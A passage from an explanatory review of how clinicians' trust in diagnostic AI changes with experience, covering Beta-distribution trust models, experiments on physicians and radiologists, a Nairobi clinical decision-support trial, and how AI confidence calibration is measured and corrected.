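- Stabilization means that trust settles with experience, because each new case makes up a smaller part of the totals. A failure on her first case would have taken the radiologist from 0.60 to 0.46. After 100 cases with an AI that is right 90% of the time, a failure would take her only from 0.74 to 0.72.

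Guo and Yang tested the model on data from 39 people who steered four simulated drones while an automated detector searched the drones' images for threats. Each person rated their trust after each of 100 trials. The model's typical error was 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.101 for an adapted version of Lee and Moray's equation. The test was fairly easy, because the model received each person's ratings for the first ten trials and every tenth trial after that. When it received them only every 25 trials, its error rose to 0.085.

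### Where trust settles

The model also gives the level that trust approaches in the long run. Let *r* be the share of cases on which the AI is right, and α₀ and β₀ the starting totals. After *n* cases there have been about *rn* successes and (1 − *r*)*n* failures, so

trust ≈ (α₀ + *rn* × *w_s*) / (α₀ + β₀ + *rn* × *w_s* + (1 − *r*)*n* × *w_f*)

As *n* grows, the starting totals become negligible. What remains has *n* in every term, so it cancels:

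long-run trust = *r* × *w_s* / (*r* × *w_s* + (1 − *r*) × *w_f*)

For an AI that is right 90% of the time, the trust of the radiologist with weights of 1 and 3 settles at 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.3), or 0.75. More cases only bring her trust closer to 0.75 and make it harder to change. If her weights were equal, they would cancel, and her trust would settle at *r*, the AI's true reliability.

This result depends on her recognizing every failure. Guo and Yang's model assumes that the person learns at once whether the machine was right, but a radiologist may never hear about a nodule that she and the AI both missed. As a hypothetical extension of the model, suppose that she doesn't notice half of the AI's failures and counts them as successes. If the AI is right on 90 of every 100 outputs, she records 95 successes and 5 failures. When successes and failures have equal weight, her trust settles at 0.95,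 above the AI's true accuracy of 0.90.

With weights of 1 and 3, it would settle at 0.86. For it to settle at 0.90, she would have to give a failure slightly more than twice the weight of a success. Giving failures extra weight is therefore a mistake when feedback is complete, but it can partly make up for failures that nobody notices. She cannot set the right weight on purpose, though, because she does not know how many failures she has missed. That number may also grow as she trusts the AI more, because she then has less reason to check it.

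### Why the same error can cost more or less trust

In the Beta model, every failure adds the same amount to β. Yang and colleagues tested whether people treat all failures alike. They showed 75 adults 150 pictures, then ran 40 trials in which participants chose which of two pictures they had seen before. In each trial, participants first answered alone, then saw a recommendation from an automated aid that was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time. They gave a final answer, learned whether that answer was correct, and then rated their trust in the aid from 0 to 100.

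| First answer | Aid's advice | Final answer | Average change in trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | +1.2 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | +1.9 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | +1.6 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | −3.7 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | −5.0 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | −4.2 |

Yang and colleagues found that participants' trust fell by 5.0 points when they gave up a right answer for the aid's wrong one, but by only 3.7 when they kept their right answer despite wrong advice. They attribute the difference to outcome bias, the tendency to judge a decision by how things turned out. A radiologist who catches an AI's error may likewise lose less trust in the AI, although the error is just as much evidence of unreliability as one that reaches the patient. The researchers found no significant effect of the outcome when the advice was correct.

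The participants chose when to follow the aid, which weakens this comparison. They probably followed it more often when their trust was high, and in the Beta model a failure lowers trust more when trust is high. Part of the difference between 5.0 and 3.7 may therefore be unrelated to the outcome.

Trust also depended on how the aid's performance compared with the participant's, which Yang and colleagues call a contrast effect. Correct advice raised trust by 1.9 points when the participant had first been wrong and by 1.2 when the participant had been right. Wrong advice seemed to lower trust more when the participant had been right (5.0 points, compared with 4.2), but that difference was not statistically significant.

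The researchers count both effects as departures from rationality, but this is debatable for the contrast effect. A case that a clinician gets right without the AI is more likely to be easy, and an AI that fails on easy cases may fail on many others. Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues cite earlier work in which operators lost more trust when automation failed at easy tasks than at difficult ones.

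Overall, wrong advice lowered trust about three times as much as correct advice raised it. The researchers take this as support for negativity bias, but under the Beta model, a person with no such bias can show the same pattern. If successes and failures carry equal weight, the ratio of the loss from a failure to the gain from a success is α/β, which is exactly 3 for someone whose trust is 0.75. Trust changes more after a failure because a person who already expects success finds a failure more surprising.

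The final level of trust is better evidence of bias. After the last trial, average trust was 57 for the aid that was right 70% of the time, 74 for the one at 80% and 82 for the one at 90%. If these ratings were probabilities and trust had settled, the long-run formula would imply that failures weighed between 1.4 and 2 times as much as successes. Neither assumption is safe, because trust may not have settled after only 40 trials, and the top of the scale, "I trust it completely", need not mean a 100% chance of being right. Still, the estimate suggests a much milder bias than the threefold difference does.

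### People whose trust follows a different course

Guo and Yang's model fitted some participants badly, so a clustering algorithm was used to group people by how well the model fitted them and how high their trust was. This produced three types. "Bayesian decision makers" changed their trust much as the model predicts, "oscillators" had trust that swung widely, and "disbelievers" reported low trust throughout. The label "Bayesian" is too strong, because a person's trust can follow the model's predictions even if the person gives failures far too much weight.

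Chung and Yang (2024), in *Predicting Trust Dynamics Type Using Seven Personal Characteristics*, found the same types among 130 people who used a worse threat detector, right in only 62% to 70% of 100 trials. There were 91 Bayesian decision makers, 25 disbelievers and 14 oscillators. The Bayesian decision makers had average weights of 2.21 for a success and 1.88 for a failure, so as a group they showed no negativity bias. The disbelievers' averages were 0.43 and 6.48. With those weights, trust in a detector that is right 66% of the time would settle at 0.11. The oscillators' fitted weights were close to zero, so under this model, the detector's performance did not explain their swings in trust.

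Low trust hurt performance on the joystick task in this experiment. Participants had to keep a drifting circle on target, and they could not see the circle while they looked at the drones' images. The disbelievers checked the images themselves in 78% of trials, compared with 51% for the Bayesian decision makers. Their detection scores were not significantly better, and their joystick scores were 19% lower. A clinician who rechecks every output of a fairly reliable AI would similarly have less time for other work.

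Knowing a clinician's type in advance would be useful. Chung and Yang tried to predict it from seven characteristics, such as neuroticism and expectations of automation, and were right for 70% of the people they tested. But labelling everyone a Bayesian decision maker would do as well, since 70% of all participants were of that type. The prediction did identify most of the disbelievers and oscillators, but it also misclassified many other people.

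In a different task, too, only some people showed a negativity bias. In *Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions* (Williams, Chapman and colleagues, 2025), 51 people supervised simulated robots that searched for survivors. About a third were "pessimistic", quick to lose trust and slow to regain it. Another 8% were "optimistic", with the opposite pattern, and the remaining 59% showed neither pattern strongly. The researchers used a different model and sorted people by different features, so these groups do not correspond to Chung and Yang's types. Both studies still suggest that a single pair of weights for all clinicians would describe many of them wrongly.

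### From laboratory tasks to diagnosis

The participants in these experiments were mostly young adults doing unfamiliar tasks, not clinicians. They usually learned within seconds whether the machine had been right, whereas physicians may wait weeks for a biopsy result or never learn the answer.

A clinician who stops using an AI may also stop receiving evidence about it. *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* (2025) accounts for this by recording no result for the robot when a person makes a delivery by hand. Bandit algorithms, which learn from results when to accept an output, have a similar problem. A doctor who dismissed an AI after a few early errors could therefore go on distrusting it long after it had improved. But operators in Lee's experiments monitored the automation they distrusted more often, which gave them more chances to correct their opinion. Whether a distrustful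 clinician does the same may depend on whether they check the AI's output or ignore it.

Some systems avoid waiting for a diagnosis by counting what users do. *CRiDiT* (2026), a testbed for trust calibration, also uses a Beta distribution, but bases it on whether the user accepted or rejected each output. A hospital could easily collect such data, but they measure reliance, not trust. Like the agreement rates discussed earlier, they also include answers that the clinician would have given without the AI. The starting value in *CRiDiT* is questionable too, because it comes from a questionnaire scored in a way that makes people who worry more about privacy appear more trusting.

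Trust can also change for reasons unrelated to the system's successes and failures. *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust* (2026) reports three experiments on the effects of giving a system feedback on its output. In tasks with an objectively correct answer, giving feedback lowered people's trust and their estimate of the system's accuracy, even when the feedback had made the system more accurate. If clinicians react the same way, a hospital that asks radiologists to report an AI's errors may lower their trust in the tool while improving it. None of the models above would predict this drop in trust, because their only inputs are the machine's performance and the person's prior trust in it.

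The Beta model also assumes that reliability is constant, but a diagnostic AI's reliability may change with a software update or a new scanner. Suppose a radiologist with equal weights of 1 has seen 1,000 cases from an AI that is right 90% of the time, and its reliability then drops to 70%. After 100 more cases, her trust has fallen only from 0.90 to 0.88. Lee and Moray's equation has the opposite problem, since only 57% of the previous trust carries over to each new trial, and almost none remains after ten. A compromise would be to shrink α and β slightly before each new case, so that old evidence gradually loses its influence.

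The finding that trust stabilizes rests on short experiments. In *Modeling Automation Trust Diffusion in Teams*, Renata and Lee point out that studies that assume trust in automation converges typically last only hours or days. They argue that over longer periods, small disturbances could lead a team's trust to quite different endpoints. This may apply more to radiologists who share a reading room and discuss an AI's mistakes than to someone working alone.

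A more basic limit is that the model keeps only one level of trust, which hides differences between types of case. In the least reliable version of Chung and Yang's experiment, the detector was right in 62 of 100 trials. Eight of its 44 alerts and 54 of its 56 all-clears were correct. Someone with a trust of 0.62 would be right about the detector's overall reliability, but would trust its alerts far too much and its all-clears too little.

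A simple remedy is to keep a separate α and β for each type of output. In this example, trust would settle near 0.18 for alerts and 0.96 for all-clears. But each pair of totals then grows more slowly, and the rarest errors take the longest to learn about. The detector missed only two threats in 100 trials, so a participant would need several hundred trials to learn how often it misses one.

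## What clinicians learn about an AI from repeated use

A radiologist who reads 30 chest X-rays a day with an AI sees several hundred of its outputs each month. In the Beta model, that is enough for her trust to settle near the AI's true reliability if she always learns whether each output was correct and gives successes and failures equal weight. Clinicians rarely get such complete feedback. Even in a recent study where physicians learned immediately how each patient had fared, most failed to notice that the AI was wrong.

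### Physicians with a false classification

In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) tested how 223 physicians made treatment decisions, rather than diagnoses, in two online experiments. Each physician imagined using a drug still under development to treat patients with an invented disease. An AI had supposedly classified every patient as having high or low sensitivity to the drug. For each patient, the physician saw the label, decided whether to give the drug and immediately learned whether the patient had recovered.

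In the first experiment, 105 physicians saw 60 patients each, 30 with each label. Whatever the label, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. Afterwards the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100. Both ratings should have been 50, because the drug raised the recovery rate by 50 percentage points. In the second experiment, another 118 physicians did the same task, but 70% of patients recovered whether or not they received the drug, so the correct rating was 0.

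| Experiment | AI's label | Treatment rate | Average rating | Correct rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective drug | Highly sensitive | 0.893 | 69.5 | 50 |
| Effective drug | Lowly sensitive | 0.557 | 51 | 50 |
| Useless drug | Highly sensitive | 0.783 | 67.6 | 0 |
| Useless drug | Lowly sensitive | 0.368 | 47.2 | 0 |

In both experiments, the physicians treated patients labeled "highly sensitive" more often and thought the drug worked better for them. In the second, they also believed that a drug with no effect worked. Because the scale had no negative values, random mistakes alone would have pushed the averages above zero, but hardly as far as 67.6 and 47.2. The physicians in the first experiment, who averaged 13 years of experience, also gave the AI's classification an average reliability rating of 3.65 out of 5, which is above the midpoint.

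### How acting on the label biased the evidence

The physicians' own choices shaped what they saw. In the first experiment, the average physician treated about 27 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients and 17 of the 30 "lowly sensitive" ones. The share of each group that recovered was therefore:

highly sensitive: 0.893 × 70% + 0.107 × 20% = 65%

lowly sensitive: 0.557 × 70% + 0.443 × 20% = 48%

A physician who only noticed which patients tended to recover would have thought the AI's labels were right, although the difference in recovery came entirely from her own prescribing. To discover that the labels were meaningless, she had to compare treated patients across the two groups and see that 70% recovered in each. To judge what the drug did for "highly sensitive" patients, she also needed to know how they fared without it, but she had left only about three of them untreated.

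That explanation does not cover the second experiment, where 70% of patients in both groups recovered whether or not they were treated. The groups differed in how many patients received the drug and then recovered, about 16 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients and 8 of the 30 "lowly sensitive" ones. Vinas and colleagues point to earlier research on causal illusions, in which people overestimate a treatment's effectiveness when both the treatment and recovery are common. This fits the finding that physicians who gave the useless drug more often also rated it as more effective, but believing in the drug could also have led them to prescribe it more.

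If a clinician orders a biopsy only when the AI suspects cancer, every cancer she confirms will be one that the AI flagged, so the AI will seem never to miss any, even if it does.

Physicians in the first experiment could sensibly have kept some of their belief in the AI if they had good reason for it, because sixty patients were too few to rule out a moderate difference in sensitivity. With 27 treated patients in one group and 17 in the other, chance alone produces a gap of 14 percentage points or more between the groups' recovery rates about a third of the time. Vinas and colleagues accept that deference may have been appropriate, since physicians learn to follow established classifications and nobody had told these physicians that the AI was untested. This defense is weaker for the second experiment, where treated and untreated patients labeled "lowly sensitive" recovered at the same rate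 on average. The average physician saw about 11 treated and 19 untreated patients with that label and still rated the drug at 47.2.

No group of physicians saw the same labels attributed to a colleague or a guideline, so the experiments do not show that labels from an AI are harder to unlearn than labels from other sources. In an earlier study by the same team, members of the public made the same mistakes with a classification that was not explicitly described as AI. Physicians' attitudes toward AI did not predict how they treated patients.

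### Feedback about the patient and feedback about the AI

People who are not clinicians have learned quickly whether to follow an AI when they were shown the correct answers. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), non-clinicians answered questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with a language model and revised their answers. Unknown to them, the model was set to argue for the correct answer always, half the time or never. When participants saw the correct answer after each conversation, they came to follow the always-right model 67% of the time and the always-wrong one 21% of the time. Without that feedback, the always-wrong model persuaded them 48% of the time and the always-right one 38%.

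Participants relied on the model from the start and stopped only when they had evidence that it was wrong. If clinicians begin the same way, without feedback they will keep their initial trust, whether or not it is warranted.

In *Learning to Trust* (2026), participants used only an AI's stated confidence to predict whether its answer was correct. Their predictions improved steadily over repeated trials, even when the researchers reversed the signal so that higher confidence meant lower accuracy.

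The participants in these two studies could judge the AI's accuracy more easily than the physicians could. Once they saw the correct answer to a question, they knew whether the AI had been right. The physicians couldn't learn this from a single recovery, because a "lowly sensitive" patient can recover on the drug even when the label is correct. They had to infer the AI's accuracy from recovery rates across many patients. The accuracy of the AIs in the two studies was also extreme, and it takes far fewer cases to tell an assistant that is always right from one that is always wrong than to tell 95% accuracy from 90%.

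Clinicians have not always learned much from direct feedback. In the study by Choudhury and colleagues, nurses and physicians found out after each written case whether the AI's recommendation had been correct. They gained 10 points for accepting a correct recommendation or rejecting a wrong one, and lost 10 for rejecting a correct one or accepting a wrong one. The first four recommendations were correct, the next two were wrong, and the AI was right on only 10 of the 21 cases. On a seven-point scale, trust fell by an average of 0.027 points per case, or about half a point over the session. The decline appeared in only one of the two sets of cases.

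A half-point difference in ratings is small for an AI that is no more accurate than a coin toss. But participants rated each recommendation, not the AI as a whole, and a recommendation that fits the patient's symptoms can deserve trust even if the AI has a poor record. The study therefore shows that the AI's record had little influence on the ratings, but it doesn't show whether participants noticed how bad that record was.

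### Ten correct suggestions

The 2023 mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues is an early example of how experience with an AI can mislead clinicians. Radiologists first saw ten correct suggestions in a row, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The accuracy of moderately experienced radiologists fell from 81.3% with correct suggestions to 24.8% with wrong ones, almost as large a drop as among inexperienced readers.

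Ten correct suggestions were evidence in the AI's favor. An AI that is right 70% of the time, as this one was on the later mammograms, gets ten in a row right less than 3% of the time, compared with 35% for an AI that is right 90% of the time. A radiologist who reasoned perfectly would have started the next 40 mammograms believing the AI was good. Hospitals can create the same belief by accident if they introduce a tool by demonstrating it on clear cases.

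The averages over all 40 mammograms do not show whether the radiologists grew warier as the errors accumulated. But RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023) reports that both inexperienced and experienced readers got faster over the course of the experiment. That could mean that they checked less, or only that they had become used to the software.

Years of practice helped in this experiment and helped more in a later one on brain scans. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers assessed 20 scans with and without an AI that sometimes marked aneurysms that were not there. When inexperienced readers saw these false findings, the share of scans they rated as unremarkable fell from 63.3% to 23.3%. For very experienced readers, it stayed at 63.3%. The very experienced readers knew more about brain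 scans, but not necessarily more about the AI. Such experience helps a clinician catch an error on the image in front of her, but she cannot learn from it how often a new tool makes errors.

### Trust that falls without feedback

Trust can also change when users aren't told the correct diagnosis. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis, decision switching*, Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025) asked 54 student and 40 qualified radiographers to look for abnormalities on X-rays of the arm and hand. The AI had done well in the laboratory but was right on only 12 of the 21 examinations in the study. Each participant saw three examinations, first without AI help, then with a heatmap of the areas that had influenced the AI, and then with the AI's diagnosis and confidence. Participants rated their trust from 0 to 5 before they began, after each examination and at the end.

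| Group | Start | During | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 4.1 | 3.5 | 3.4 |
| Qualified radiographers | 3.9 | 3.0 | 3.2 |

Trust fell appropriately, since an AI that is right 57% of the time deserves little trust. But participants never learned the correct diagnoses, so they could judge the AI only by how plausible its output looked and how well it matched their own readings. Those readings agreed with the reference diagnosis only about 52% of the time, so a good AI might also have lost trust by disagreeing with them. Participants first rated their trust before seeing the AI, so some of the fall may reflect a loss of general optimism. Sixteen people had also dropped out by the final rating.

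### Giving radiologists the statistics

If clinicians cannot keep an accurate tally of the AI's successes and failures, a hospital could keep it for them. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Domain Experts Rely on AI Appropriately?*, tried this with eight radiologists who looked for prostate cancer on MRI scans. Biopsies had established the correct answer for each case. In the first study, the radiologists diagnosed 75 cases alone, then saw the AI's prediction and gave a final answer. At least 30 days later, they saw a page of statistics on those cases: their own accuracy before and after seeing the AI's prediction, the AI's accuracy, and how many of their changed answers had been right. They had to answer a question about the page to show they had read it. They then diagnosed 100 more cases, 50 of which they had seen before, seeing the AI's prediction from the start.

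On the 50 repeated cases, the radiologists' accuracy was as follows:

- 62.5% in the first study, before they saw the AI's prediction;
- 65.7% in the first study, after they saw it;
- 64.7% in the second study, with the statistics and the prediction shown first.

The AI alone was 70.0% accurate. The difference between the two assisted results was not statistically significant, so the statistics did not measurably improve diagnosis. The radiologists agreed with the AI slightly more often in the second study, in 78.4% of cases compared with 75.5%. But they also saw the AI's answer first in that study, which could have raised agreement without any effect from the statistics, and half the cases were new.

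The statistics may have failed because an overall accuracy figure does not help a radiologist decide which disagreements to concede. In the first study, the radiologists disagreed with the AI in about 23 of the 75 cases and switched to its answer in only 20% of those. The reported accuracies imply that the AI was right in about 60% of the disagreements, which is a reason to switch more often, but not a strong one.

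The radiologists rarely switched to the AI's answer, but their switches were fairly well chosen. Chen and colleagues say they seldom changed an answer the AI agreed with. Assuming they never did, they switched in about 25% of the cases where they were wrong and the AI was right (their relative AI reliance). They kept their own answer in about 87% of the cases where they were right and the AI was wrong (their relative self-reliance), so they switched in only about 13% of those. This suggests they had some ability to tell good advice from bad before anyone gave them statistics. The page of statistics gave only totals, but they needed to know where the AI tends to fail.

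### What daily users say they have learned

*Expert Perspectives on Transparency and Trust in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Sriviboon and Jiamsanguanwong, 2026) reports interviews with 10 AI experts and 11 radiologists in Thailand. The radiologists had used AI on chest X-rays every day for four years, reading about 31 X-rays a day, or tens of thousands in total. One said, "We know which findings it's good or weak at." Several described learning which findings the AI often gets wrong and rechecking those, while moving faster through cases it handles well.

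This is the specific, case-by-case trust that Lee and See called for. The errors the radiologists named were mostly false alarms, where the AI mistook things like nipple shadows, heart monitor leads or bone for disease. A radiologist can recognize these on the image within seconds, without a biopsy or a follow-up call. She can't learn this way from a nodule that both she and the AI overlooked. The interviews also record only what the radiologists said about themselves, and nobody checked whether they looked harder at the findings where the AI was weak.

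*Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology* (Del Gaizo, Del Gaizo and Shahoumian, 2026) reports a survey of 65 US radiologists who read scans remotely and used software daily that marked suspected bleeding on head CTs. Of these, 50.8% said they trusted the AI when it agreed with their own interpretation, but 3.1% (2 radiologists) said they trusted it when it conflicted with their first impression.

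Trust that depends on agreement limits what an AI can add, because agreement may make a radiologist more confident, but only a conflicting output can correct her diagnosis. Some of the distrust may be justified, because bleeding is rare in this work and many of the AI's flags were false. Only 18.5% of respondents thought false alarms were infrequent enough to be acceptable. But the question about disagreement did not distinguish a flag on a scan that looks normal from a negative result on a scan that shows bleeding, and these may deserve different responses.

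Clinicians who judge an AI by how often it agrees with them will misestimate its accuracy. Suppose a radiologist is right on 90% of scans and the AI on 95%, and their errors are independent. They will agree on 86% of scans, either because both are right (0.90 × 0.95) or because both are wrong (0.10 × 0.05). If she treats the agreement rate as the AI's accuracy, she will conclude that it is right 86% of the time and therefore less accurate than she is. An AI that made exactly the same mistakes as she does would appear to be right every time.

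Use can also destroy trust. *Implementing an Artificial Intelligence Decision Support System in Radiology* followed a hospital's introduction of an AI. Radiologists there were cautiously willing at first, but they lost trust once they saw its false positives and low sensitivity in practice. One trainee called it "too junior". *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a scoping review, found studies in which trust collapsed after users saw errors, even though the AI was performing as well as expected. These users had not learned that occasional errors are compatible with the AI's stated accuracy.

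### Learning with coaching in Nairobi

The largest record of clinicians adapting to an AI over time comes from Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in Nairobi. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, studied 39,849 visits over eleven weeks. Penda randomly gave half the clinicians in each clinic access to AI Consult, a tool that used an OpenAI language model to review their notes in the background. It flagged them green for no concern, yellow for advice, or red for a warning that the clinician had to read before continuing but could then ignore. For the other clinicians, the model ran without showing its output, so the researchers knew what they would have seen. OpenAI funded the study and took part in it.

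Penda tracked the "left in red" rate, the share of visits in which the final output in any category was still red. This began at 35–40% in both groups, so clinicians were ignoring many of the warnings. In the first month, the rate was only slightly lower among clinicians with the tool than among those without it. Penda then began to coach the clinicians with the tool. Colleagues presented real cases in which a warning had improved care, and each clinician saw how their own rate compared with everyone else's. The rate fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at 40% among the others.

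A month of exposure alone had therefore done little. Alongside the coaching, however, Penda had also sped up the software, which had often responded only after the clinician had moved on. Not everyone learned. The clinicians who left the most visits in red got worse again toward the end, and Korom and colleagues suspect they had lost interest.

A lower "left in red" rate shows that clinicians relied on the AI more, but not that their trust was better calibrated, since the rate would also fall if they obeyed mistaken warnings. Ratings by independent physicians help to separate the two. The physicians found diagnostic errors in 46.2% of visits that ended with a red output for diagnosis and 20.5% of those that ended green, so it made sense to take these warnings more seriously. For investigations, such as laboratory tests, errors were about as common in visits that ended red (29.4%) as in those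 that ended green (30.7%), although few ended red. A clinician with well-calibrated trust would have given less weight to warnings about tests than to warnings about diagnosis. Penda's measure gave clinicians no reason to do so, because a visit counted against them if it ended red in any category.

Clinicians also learned what the AI would flag and began to avoid warnings in advance. The share of visits in which the tool's first output was red in at least one category fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians who could see the output, while it stayed at 45–50% among those who could not. To the extent that the warnings were sound, the clinicians who saw them had become better at their own work, a benefit that a measure of trust would not capture.

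Patients also seem to have benefited. After the first month, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors than those without it. During the first month, the difference was 6%, too small to distinguish from chance. The margins of error for the two figures overlap widely, so the increase is less certain than the later benefit.

### Why clinics teach poorly

In every experiment where people learned much about an AI's accuracy, they got quick and complete feedback on when it was right. In a clinic, this feedback is often late or missing. Penda phoned patients eight days after their visit, and about 61% did not respond. The rest said whether they felt better, which is weak evidence about a diagnosis because many people recover after a wrong one and some stay ill after a right one.

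The feedback clinicians do get is a biased sample, because they tend to investigate what the AI flags and not what it clears. Suppose the AI from the first section, with a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 90%, reads 1,000 chest X-rays, of which 100 show a nodule. If a radiologist orders a CT scan for all 185 flagged patients and nobody else, she learns that 95 flags were right and 90 were wrong. The AI was right in 51% of the cases she checked, but in 90.5% of all 1,000. She learns nothing about the 5 nodules it missed. If it had missed 30, she would have confirmed 70 flags instead of 95, and would have had no way of knowing about the other 30 nodules.

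The survey of remote radiologists fits this pattern. In free-text comments, 22 respondents complained of false alarms and 4 mentioned missed bleeding. Misses may have been less common, but they are also harder to notice. A clinician may therefore distrust the AI's alerts but trust it when it flags nothing, and daily experience will seldom correct that trust.

Clinicians learn slowly from an AI's errors when those errors are rare, even if someone checks. In a large Swedish trial of AI-supported mammography, which *Augmentation or erosion?* summarizes, screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women. Another 1.55 per 1,000 were interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screening rounds. A radiologist who reads 5,000 mammograms a year could expect about eight interval cancers among those women, possibly diagnosed many months later and at another hospital. Some would have been invisible on the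 original image, so not all of them would be AI errors.

To tell an AI that finds 90% of cancers from one that finds 80%, a radiologist would need to see its results on about 85 cancers, by the usual statistical standards. At roughly 8 cancers per 1,000 women, that means more than 10,000 mammograms, and she would have to know whether each woman had cancer. *Artificial intelligence and breast cancer screening in Serbia* quotes a radiologist who wanted to test an AI personally "through thousands and thousands of mammograms" before trusting it, which roughly matches this estimate. A hospital that pools the results of all its radiologists could collect that many cases much sooner than any one of them.

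By the time a clinician has learned how an AI behaves, it may have changed. Penda's first version of AI Consult, in 2024, gave advice only when a clinician clicked a button. The second ran automatically, and during its first month in use Penda adjusted its instructions, warning thresholds and speed. The design also allows Penda to replace the underlying language model. A clinician who learned in February to ignore a certain kind of red warning might have been wrong to ignore it in March.

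An AI can also become less reliable when its software stays the same, because patients, scanners or record-keeping change. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a sepsis model already in use at hospitals that scored an AUC of only 0.63 in an independent test. Clinicians who used it routinely had not noticed that its risk estimates had become inaccurate. A clinician could see that a particular patient with a low score was clearly ill, but finding out that the scores were wrong on average required collecting the outcomes of many patients, including those for whom the model had raised no alarm.

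## When an AI's stated confidence can be believed

Clinicians rarely see enough confirmed diagnoses to work out how often an AI is right. A confidence figure beside each output could provide this information, but only if outputs marked 80% confident, for example, are right about 80% of the time. Developers can test this on past cases with known diagnoses and can often correct any mismatch. The correction may stop working when the AI is used at another hospital or the patients change.

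### How to check a confidence figure

An AI's confidence is perfectly calibrated if, for every value *p*,

P(the AI is right | its stated confidence is *p*) = *p*

An AI's confidence must match its accuracy at every level of confidence, not just on average. Nobody can check this exactly, because too few outputs share the same confidence. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) describes the usual solution, which is to sort the outputs into bins of similar confidence and compare each bin's average confidence with the share of its outputs that were right.

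Suppose an AI reads 1,000 chest X-rays and its outputs fall into three bins.

| Stated confidence | Outputs | Right | Share right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 200 | 170 | 85% | 10 points |
| 85% | 500 | 400 | 80% | 5 points |
| 75% | 300 | 225 | 75% | 0 points |

A reliability diagram plots the AI's stated confidence on the horizontal axis and the share of cases it got right on the vertical axis. For a perfectly calibrated AI, every point lies on the diagonal. Here the point for the 75% bin lies on the diagonal and the other two lie below it, which means the AI is overconfident in those two bins.

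The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of outputs in each bin:

ECE = 0.2 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.045

The average gap is only 4.5 points, but the gap is largest in the outputs that a radiologist has least reason to check. At 95% confidence she would expect 10 errors among 200 outputs, and there are 30. For high-risk uses, Guo and colleagues therefore also give the maximum calibration error, the largest gap in any bin, which is 0.10 here. The ECE also doesn't distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence, so it would still be 0.045 if the AI had been underconfident by the same amounts.

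Errors can also cancel out within a bin. Suppose half of the 500 outputs at 85% confidence concern large nodules, and the AI is right on 240 of those 250. The other half concern faint nodules, and it is right on 160. Overall it is right on 400 of 500, or 80%, so the bin shows a gap of only 5 points, even though the AI is underconfident by 11 points on large nodules and overconfident by 21 points on faint ones.

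Another common measure, the Brier score, needs no bins. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the AI was right and 0 if it was wrong. An output at 95% confidence has a squared difference of 0.0025 if it is right and 0.9025 if it is wrong. Lower scores are better, and the AI in the example scores 0.165.

If the AI's confidence figures were corrected to 85%, 80% and 75%, its Brier score would be 0.162. The score would barely improve because most of it comes from the AI's 205 wrong answers, which would still be wrong. Hoessly (2025) warns in *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models* that a low Brier score does not show that a model is well calibrated.

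### Calibrated but useless

If one patient in ten has a disease, an AI that gives every patient a probability of 10% is perfectly calibrated, with an ECE of 0. Its Brier score, as Hoessly calculates, is 0.09, which looks better than the X-ray AI's 0.165. But it doesn't help a clinician decide which patients are ill, because it has no discrimination. Its AUC is 0.5, the same as random guessing. The Brier score is low only because most patients are healthy, so Hoessly advises against comparing Brier scores from different populations.

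An AI can also discriminate well but be badly calibrated. In *Diagnostic Accuracy of Multimodal Large Language Models*, Abou-Bakr, Saad and colleagues (2026) gave two language models a history and photograph for each of 200 patients, each with one of four blistering mouth diseases. The models assigned a probability to each disease and separately rated their confidence as low (below 50%), moderate (50–79%) or high.

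Claude Opus 4.7 had an AUC of 0.998 but an ECE of 0.251, three times that of Gemini Pro 3 (0.083). Most of Claude's calibration error was underconfidence. It gave 94 answers a moderate confidence rating, and 92 of them were right. But a clinician who checked only its 18 low-confidence answers would have found 14 of its 16 errors. Gemini rated no answers as low-confidence, so the clinician would have had to check its 72 moderate-confidence answers to find 20 of its 28 errors.

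The less well calibrated model gave more useful warnings on these cases. The task was unusually constrained, though, because both models chose from a fixed list of four equally common diseases, one of which every patient had.

Poor calibration is also easier to fix than a failure to distinguish right answers from wrong ones. If an AI gives higher confidence to its right answers than to its wrong ones, developers can adjust the scores to match how often it is right, but no adjustment can separate the answers if they all have the same score.

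### Two ways to correct the numbers

Guo and colleagues found that the large neural networks of 2017 were more accurate than older, smaller ones but much more overconfident. They suggest this comes from training. Once a network classifies almost all of its training examples correctly, it can still improve its training score by moving its probabilities closer to 100%. According to *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* (2026), later research found that vision transformers, a newer type of image network, are better calibrated without any correction.

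The simplest correction is temperature scaling:

1. The network computes a raw score for each possible answer. A formula called softmax turns these scores into probabilities that add up to 100%.
2. Developers run the finished network on cases that it has not seen in training and whose diagnoses they know.
3. They search for one number, the temperature *T*, that makes the probabilities fit those diagnoses best when every raw score is divided by it.
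4. For each new patient, the software divides the scores by *T* before it applies softmax.

A temperature above 1 lowers the AI's confidence. With two possible answers, a temperature of 2 takes the square root of the odds, so 95% confidence (odds of 19:1) becomes 81% (4.4:1). The order of the answers stays the same, so the AI's accuracy doesn't change. In one test on photographs of 100 kinds of everyday objects and animals, temperature scaling cut a network's expected calibration error (ECE) from 16.5% to 1.3%.

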